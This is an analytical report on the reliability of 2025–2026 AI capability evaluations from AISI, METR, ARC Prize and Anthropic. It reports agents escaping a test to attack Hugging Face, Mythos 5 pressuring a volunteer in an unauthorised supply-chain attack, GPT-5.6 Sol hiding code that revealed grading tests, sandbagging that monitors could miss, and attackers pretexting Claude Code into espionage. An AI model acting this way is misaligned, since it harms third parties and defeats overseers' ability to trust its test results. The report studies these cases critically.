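In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time *D* at 8 months. The December report called this an upper bound, so progress might already have been faster. In February 2026 AISI internally estimated *D* at 4.7 months, but it didn't report this figure until the May 2026 post. Between February and May, anyone relying on the December report was still planning with the older, longer doubling time.

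Part of the drop comes from measuring a different period. The 8-month trend in the December report starts in early 2023, while the 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. The two numbers are compatible if progress sped up, which is how AISI interprets them.

### What the doubling time does to a date

Over one year, an 8-month doubling time multiplies task length by 2^(12 ÷ 8), or 2.8. A 4.7-month doubling time multiplies it by 5.9. The time needed to reach a threshold is

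*months = D × log₂(threshold ÷ starting horizon).*

Take Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes as the start, and a working day of eight hours as the threshold. Eight hours is 30 times as long, which takes 4.9 doublings. Anthropic released the model at the end of September 2025, so the threshold falls on these dates:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Months to reach eight hours | Approximate date |
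|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 39 | January 2029 |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 24.5 | October 2027 |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 23 | September 2027 |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 20 | June 2027 |

The rows for 4.1 and 5.0 months show the range AISI found when it refitted the curve, leaving out one model at a time. The range spans only four months. This check shows that no single past model determines the curve, but not that the next model will follow it.

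In May 2026 AISI said that the next models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. The suite contains six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth whenever AISI lifted the token limit. On this small set of tasks, models passed the eight-hour mark more than a year before the date in even the fastest row of the table. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

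The doubling time also affects where to set an alert threshold. If a government tests models every six months and wants a warning before their time horizon reaches eight hours, an 8-month doubling time requires a threshold of 4.8 hours, because a horizon of that length could grow to eight hours before the next test. With a 4.7-month doubling time, the threshold has to be 3.3 hours, so one based on the December figure of 8 months would have left too little margin.

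### How much the trend can bear

Six long tasks is a small sample, and a different six might have proved harder. AISI has human timings for only some of the six. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, so once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its score can't show whether its limit is 15 hours or 100. AISI says the newest models are at the edge of what the suite can measure.

The token limit makes old and new models comparable, but it understates what the new ones can do, since they gain most from a higher limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A later AISI study found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the limit the testers chose.

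A better harness can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs. After two weeks of independent work on the harness, AISI reached the same success rate on a set of cyber tasks with about 13% of the tokens.

AISI sees some support for its estimate in results from the research non-profit METR, whose software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The agreement is some evidence because the tasks differ, but it is weaker than two fully independent results would be, since AISI borrowed the method from METR and both organisations test many of the same models.

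Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* disputes that there was any sudden jump. The Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, says the newest models are "in line with long term trends". It cites a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year. This is fair evidence about software engineering, but a test capped at 100% can't show a large jump near the top, and an accurate forecast about repairing software is weak evidence about breaking into networks. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the new models performed well above its own earlier trend.

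Outsiders can check only part of AISI's work. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and the December report does not name the models or companies behind its results. The May post names them, so METR and the developers can at least compare those results with their own.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. As recently as July 2026, AISI warned that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Success on these ranges is therefore little evidence that a model could attack a defended network without being detected.

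AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, addresses some of these objections. It imitates the Windows network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. The network's machines have automated protection, and unlike in AISI's earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route for the model to find. The model starts without a login and must obtain the stored password data of an administrator in the research part of the network.

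AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had succeeded, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. A technical fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Several headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time, a little over five hours. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

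Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, adds that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year but progress still exceeded them. One wrong forecast could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the method reacts too slowly. Results on the range also gave no early warning, because one generation of models failed every run and the next passed every run.

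The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, a better harness or a human helper could all improve the results, so the description is right in that respect. It is less clearly right about the difficulty of the network. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. No human defenders were watching, and the models ran without the public versions' safeguards. A real company with a competent security team might be harder to attack than Zero Energy, though many companies are probably easier.

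Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to fix flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. None of the security measures he listed was new, and most are worth taking against human attackers even if AISI has overestimated the models.

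Zero Energy also tests a developer's claim about its own product. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's result supports that caution, and AISI doesn't profit from making the model look powerful. But the result came about three months after the model's release, too late to inform outsiders beforehand.

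### Ability and behaviour

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as a complete cyberattack carried out by AI alone. In AISI's own incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code while trying to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on.

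By June, AISI's reports had given fair warning that models could do such things. GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 out of 10 attempts, and cyber skills were improving faster than the trend. The reports gave much less warning that models would attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. AISI's trends measure ability, or how often a model succeeds at a task when told to do it. The incidents also depended on behaviour, or what a model does when it has a choice.

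A simple calculation separates the two:

*expected incidents = runs × share with an unauthorised attempt × share of attempts that succeed*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers run agents 100,000 times and that an agent attempts something unauthorised once in every 1,000 runs. If 5% of attempts succeed, there will be 5 incidents. If ability improves until 60% succeed, there will be 60, even though the agents are no more inclined to misbehave. Rising ability is therefore a warning sign even with no change in behaviour. However, the trends don't measure how often agents make unauthorised attempts. If agents never made any, greater ability would cause no incidents of this type, although people could still misuse it.

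The December report was mildly reassuring about models' behaviour. AISI had searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It found no model that reasoned openly about doing so, and no evidence of models trying to replicate without being asked. AISI noted that its monitors could miss sandbagging that a model didn't write down. A search for sandbagging also wouldn't reveal whether a model was willing to attack outside targets.

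AISI did study behaviour before the summer. Its posts in April 2026 included work on when models act against their users' intentions and whether they would sabotage safety research. In another experiment that month, an agent in a closed test environment identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research. This was a useful warning about how much an agent can learn from inside a test. But these were separate studies, not a regular series like the cyber horizons, so readers had no baseline for noticing change.

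AISI's later posts come closer to providing an indicator of behaviour. On 21 July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This affects the ability scores too, since a model that passes by cheating may lack the skill the test was meant to measure. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Repeating that comparison for each new model would provide a true indicator of behaviour.

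Rare behaviour needs many more runs than ability does. In the December report AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, ten runs have only about a 10% chance of showing it even once:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.*

A 95% chance takes about 300 runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, that would be roughly $50,000 for one model in one scenario.

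## Disputed scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

The way testers treat cheating, which AISI found in all its cyber evaluations, can greatly change a score. In June 2026 METR used one set of runs to produce three estimates of the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle: about 11 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. In September, ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests called ARC-AGI, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same games. The scores differ because of choices about what counts as a success and what help the model gets, not because anyone miscounted. There is a reasonable case for most of those choices.

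### How METR measures a time horizon

AISI borrowed its time-horizon method from METR, which explains the original in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings. METR then runs a model six times on each task, reviews the runs for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

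*P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)*

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50% horizon, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *H*. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%, which works out as *H ÷ 4^(1 ÷ b)*.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both readings from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

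| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. A journalist could honestly report either a large gain or almost no change, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure of either.

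People also misread the unit. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, and the model usually finishes much faster. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, so the model doesn't have a 50% chance on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

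### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some submissions it hid code that revealed the tests METR would use for marking. In another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

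| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An example with invented numbers shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts day-long tasks 20 times, with 4 honest successes, 8 honest failures and 8 cheats. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the tester drops those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The odds of success are six times as high in the last case as in the first. On a curve as flat as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, multiplying the odds by six at every task length multiplies the horizon by about 20. Small changes in how testers mark long tasks therefore change the estimate a lot.

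Each treatment also has a bias. Counting cheats as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Dropping them assumes that the cheated runs would have gone like the others, which is doubtful if a model cheats mainly on hard tasks. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get a pass mark, which is a poor guide to whether the model can do the work. The cheating is still evidence of skill when judging cyber risk, because attackers also find and exploit hidden weaknesses.

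METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded instead from the long-term trend and other test scores shared by OpenAI that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't verify it from the time-horizon test. METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model seems to cheat less, its score will be easier to calculate, but testers will have to consider whether it has learned to hide the cheating.

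An assessor doesn't always need to choose between the three estimates. If a government has set its threshold at eight hours, all three exceed it, and waiting for agreement on how to count cheating would be a mistake. If the threshold is 40 hours, the result depends on how cheating is counted, so the assessor should ask for further tests. Averaging the estimates wouldn't help, because the average wouldn't correspond to any one way of counting cheating.

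### Too few long tasks

Cheating damaged the Sol estimate so much partly because METR had few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Only 31 of these take people eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for only five of those. Dropping Sol's cheated runs left no data for several informative long tasks.

Like AISI, METR is running out of tasks that the newest models fail. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By February METR (2026) was calling the larger suite "nearly saturated", and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Two of Sol's three estimates are far above 16 hours, and so is the top of the interval for the third.

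The choice of tasks also affects estimates of shorter horizons. When METR changed the suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Differences between old and new estimates may therefore come from the change in tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside analyst, retested METR's result in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human timings and for people who failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on a very small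 and biased sample of human testers. The retest partly answers this objection, because a biased sample could badly distort the hours attached to each model while leaving the growth rate almost unchanged. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time could also be wrong.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's estimates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, are around 5 minutes, which is within that range. Some of the fast growth that METR measures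 since 2024 may therefore come from models crossing this range. Models with horizons of several hours are well past it.

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. The tasks are self-contained and software can mark them, whereas most jobs depend on context and other people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives a rough idea of the difference. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing an estimated 46% of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks and 35% of its four- to eight-hour ones, up from 23% and 13% in March. An agent with a 12-hour horizon on such work would complete well over half of the tasks in each group.

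Naam concludes from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do in practice, and that the gap between the chart and practice is widening. He is right that nobody should use METR's hours to predict how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over. But the chart itself measures a stated set of tasks, so calling it "wrong" is too strong. OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. The company estimates both the success rates and the human times, and its staff may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

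METR has begun to fill the gaps with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which updated its capability measurements on 20 November. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

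### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 was about how to mark the runs, while the one over GPT-6 Astra's score was about the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve all of the games.

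ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own system for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort (costs here are to the nearest $100):

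| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

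The harness affected scores more than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better scores also cost less to obtain. In the Standard column, low effort oddly did worse than none. That may be noise, but ARC Prize's announcement gives no uncertainty intervals to check it against.

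OpenAI had argued since July that the Standard harness understates its models' abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once the harness retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to pass under those conditions. It now reports both scores with clear labels.

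Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Comparing Astra with a rival requires the Standard score. But anyone judging how dangerous a model could be should look at its best score under any realistic conditions, since a malicious user will not choose the less helpful software. The 99.9% is more relevant for that purpose, even though it makes OpenAI look better.

Many reports mistakenly compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which makes Astra look about 13 times as good. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times as high. The Next Web acknowledged that its own launch coverage had compared the 99.9% and 7.8% scores without noting that the harnesses differed.

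### What the score says about general intelligence

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that it left no room for improvement on the test. ARC Prize, which launched the test, considered the result a major milestone towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove this. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

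Critics concentrated on the harness. Simon Willison, who writes a technology blog, noted at launch that the 99.9% depended on OpenAI's custom software. The Next Web's headline went further and credited the harness instead of the model. That is hard to believe, because similar settings only tripled Sol's score. The same factor applied to Sol's 7.8% would give about 23%, still far below Astra's score. The harness removed an obstacle, but Astra could benefit from that in a way Sol could not.

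ARC Prize's efficiency data also favour Astra. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. After seeing this result, ARC Prize openly said that it had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

The better objection to talk of AGI is that Astra's skill at these games may not carry over to other work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants. This is one person's judgement of a later model. But ARC-AGI-3 partly tests whether a model can work out an unstated goal, so his complaint suggests that success in the games is a poor guide to how well a model works with people. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations suggests the same.

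### Faulty test problems

Some scores are misleading because the questions are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI developers used for years to advertise their models' coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose the 138 because models often failed them, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so adding a fixed amount to an old score wouldn't correct it. The research group Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

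Epoch had to fix FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of all the problems and left 43 in the hardest tier, down from 50. OpenAI's claim that Astra scored 98% on that tier means little unless readers know which version OpenAI used. METR's January update removed or changed a similar share of its tasks, 68 of the original 170, mostly because instructions were confusing, the marking had errors, or models could easily cheat.

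These audits are a reason to have more trust in the organisations that publish them, but not in the old scores. Assessors should ask which version of a test produced a result and whether anyone has checked the problems that models fail.

### The facts a capability claim should carry

An international body gives authority to any score it repeats, so it should first obtain seven facts about the score. The table covers these facts for each model's best-known score.

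| Fact | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | METR had the final version and a "railfree" one; its post does not specify which produced the score | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort |
| Harness | METR's own | Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's context management |
| Budget | A token and time limit; no figure in the post | $18,817 |
| Number of attempts | Six per task is METR's normal practice | Not given in the announcement |
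| Treatment of cheating | Counted as failure, with two alternatives published | No rule given in the announcement |
| Uncertainty interval | 5 to 40 hours | None given |
| Who ran the test | METR, under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI | ARC Prize |

Even two unusually open organisations leave gaps in what they publish. Most of these gaps could be filled with one line each, and if a body routinely asked for the missing entries, testers would soon supply them in advance.

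The effort setting can even change how models rank. In late November, thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a widely used ranking by Artificial Analysis at its maximum effort setting, but that at the next setting down "everyone is tied at 62".

Fithian would add diagnostic plots to any published time horizon so readers can see whether the fitted curve matches the task results. The plots would help specialists more than ministers, but an international body includes both. They would be especially useful as test suites add longer tasks, for which there are few human timings.

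Besides the tester's name, the last row should record who paid, what the tester could see, and who could stop publication. METR disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this kind of access still depends on company policy.

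A short note can include all this, and for Sol it might read: "In June 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours), using its own harness and counting cheating as failure. OpenAI granted METR access, and the estimate was subject to OpenAI's review. Other ways of treating cheating give estimates of 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust."

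## Two warnings from Anthropic and how they were checked

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In April 2026, it announced a model whose hacking skills it considered too dangerous for general release. Unlike METR and ARC Prize, which report on models that other organisations built, Anthropic was warning about its own. A developer usually knows more about its own model than any outsider does, but it also has a product to sell. Outsiders could test the April claim because some of them had the model, but the evidence for the November claim was mostly in logs that only Anthropic held.

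### The espionage report

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that only "a handful" succeeded. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts and notified affected organisations. The public learned of the operation about two months after Anthropic first detected it.

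The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside their own software. They told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless in isolation and gave them to several copies of the model. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take.

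Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It adds that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90% estimate is based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and Anthropic does not say what it counts as a unit of work. In one of its examples, the model works for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. The human share is then about 1% to 14% of the working time, but 100% of the decisions to go ahead with an attack.

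Anthropic could also see only what happened on Claude. The true share is

*model's actions ÷ (model's actions + visible human actions + actions elsewhere).*

As a hypothetical example, if the logs showed 850 actions by the model and 150 by people, the model's share would appear to be 85%. But if the operators took another 500 steps with other tools, not recorded in the logs, the model's actual share would be about 57%. Anthropic's estimate may be right, but nobody can judge it without knowing how the company accounted for work it couldn't see.

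### The missing evidence

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. Security companies often publish them when they report a break-in. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value" and complained that it gave no hint of how Anthropic had identified the attackers.

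Beaumont was right that defenders could do little with the report. His point about ordinary tools is weaker, because Anthropic said that most of the tools were standard, and its main claim was about who operated them. Some critics went further and called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Missing evidence is a reason to withhold belief, but it doesn't show that anyone invented the campaign.

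Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This was reasonable because attackers can also use public indicators to learn what to change. But the public doesn't know what the recipients concluded. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but shared some of the concern about transparency.

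The attribution to China is the hardest part to check. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it but published no evidence for it, which left the Chinese government with nothing specific to confirm or refute. A general denial from the Chinese government would reveal little, because a government would deny such a charge whether or not it was true. An offer to investigate particular accounts or network addresses would be more informative, but Anthropic would first have to share them.

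Press coverage can make the evidence look broader than it is. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists 34 reports under this incident, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Unless a reporter obtained separate records, all 34 depend on Anthropic's account.

Later evidence makes the campaign more plausible without confirming it. AISI put the cyber time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two weeks after Anthropic detected the operation, at only 16 minutes. That seems hard to reconcile with a model that works on an attack for hours. But that horizon requires an 80% success rate, and an attacker with 30 targets needs much less. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the attackers would expect three break-ins, and the chance of at least one would be

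*1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.*

This is consistent with a handful of successes. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without human direction, so AI can clearly carry out most of an attack. Neither fact identifies GTG-1002 or supports the 80 to 90% estimate. Someone would have to compare Anthropic's logs with the victims' records to confirm the identification and the estimate.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

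On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three had fixed these flaws by the announcement.

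Finding a flaw is a different skill from building an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried about the ability to build exploits. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

Anthropic therefore kept the model off general sale. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later added about 150 organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. According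 to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, a successor, Mythos 5, became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government approved. British access to such models was also disputed. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

Anthropic couldn't publish the unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so it published cryptographic hashes of the details of many of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different code. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. A match doesn't prove that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without help. But outsiders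 will notice if Anthropic never releases a document that matches a published hash, so it can't quietly drop claims that turn out to be wrong.

### The charge of hype

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected a day after the announcement. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, argued that:

- the testers had turned off sandboxing, a barrier that stops an attack on one program from reaching the rest of the computer;
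- open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos could do;
- the model was only incrementally better than recent ones.

He felt that "to a certain degree" the public had been "played", but he accepted the demonstration as proof that regulation and security needed to improve. He also criticized press coverage, including a New York Times column that imagined children accidentally blowing up the power grid.

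Marcus's better-known phrase comes from a later argument. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he responded in May to people who treated METR's time-horizon chart as a measure of general intelligence. He was right that the chart covers only software tasks, but this is irrelevant to whether Mythos is good at hacking.

The writer Cal Newport pointed out that AI models had been finding software flaws for years. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, he compared Mythos's 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and saw solid progress but no "nightmarish leap". He added that it was hard to be sure while Anthropic kept the model private.

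Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, gave the most careful public answer. Epoch combined about 15 cyber tests, most of them about building exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). "Incremental" therefore understates the improvement in exploits. The benchmark that Newport cited doesn't contradict this, because Epoch considers it almost exhausted, which leaves little room for the strongest models to differ in score. Epoch's revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6 narrows the gap on that benchmark further.

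Marcus's objection about sandboxing holds up better. One test in the index, ExploitBench, leaves standard protections on, and Mythos did well there too. But a model can get the highest score on that test by running code of the attacker's choice inside the browser's sandbox, without escaping from it. His point about open-weight models also has some support. In July, AISI found that these models trailed the leading ones on cyber tests by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

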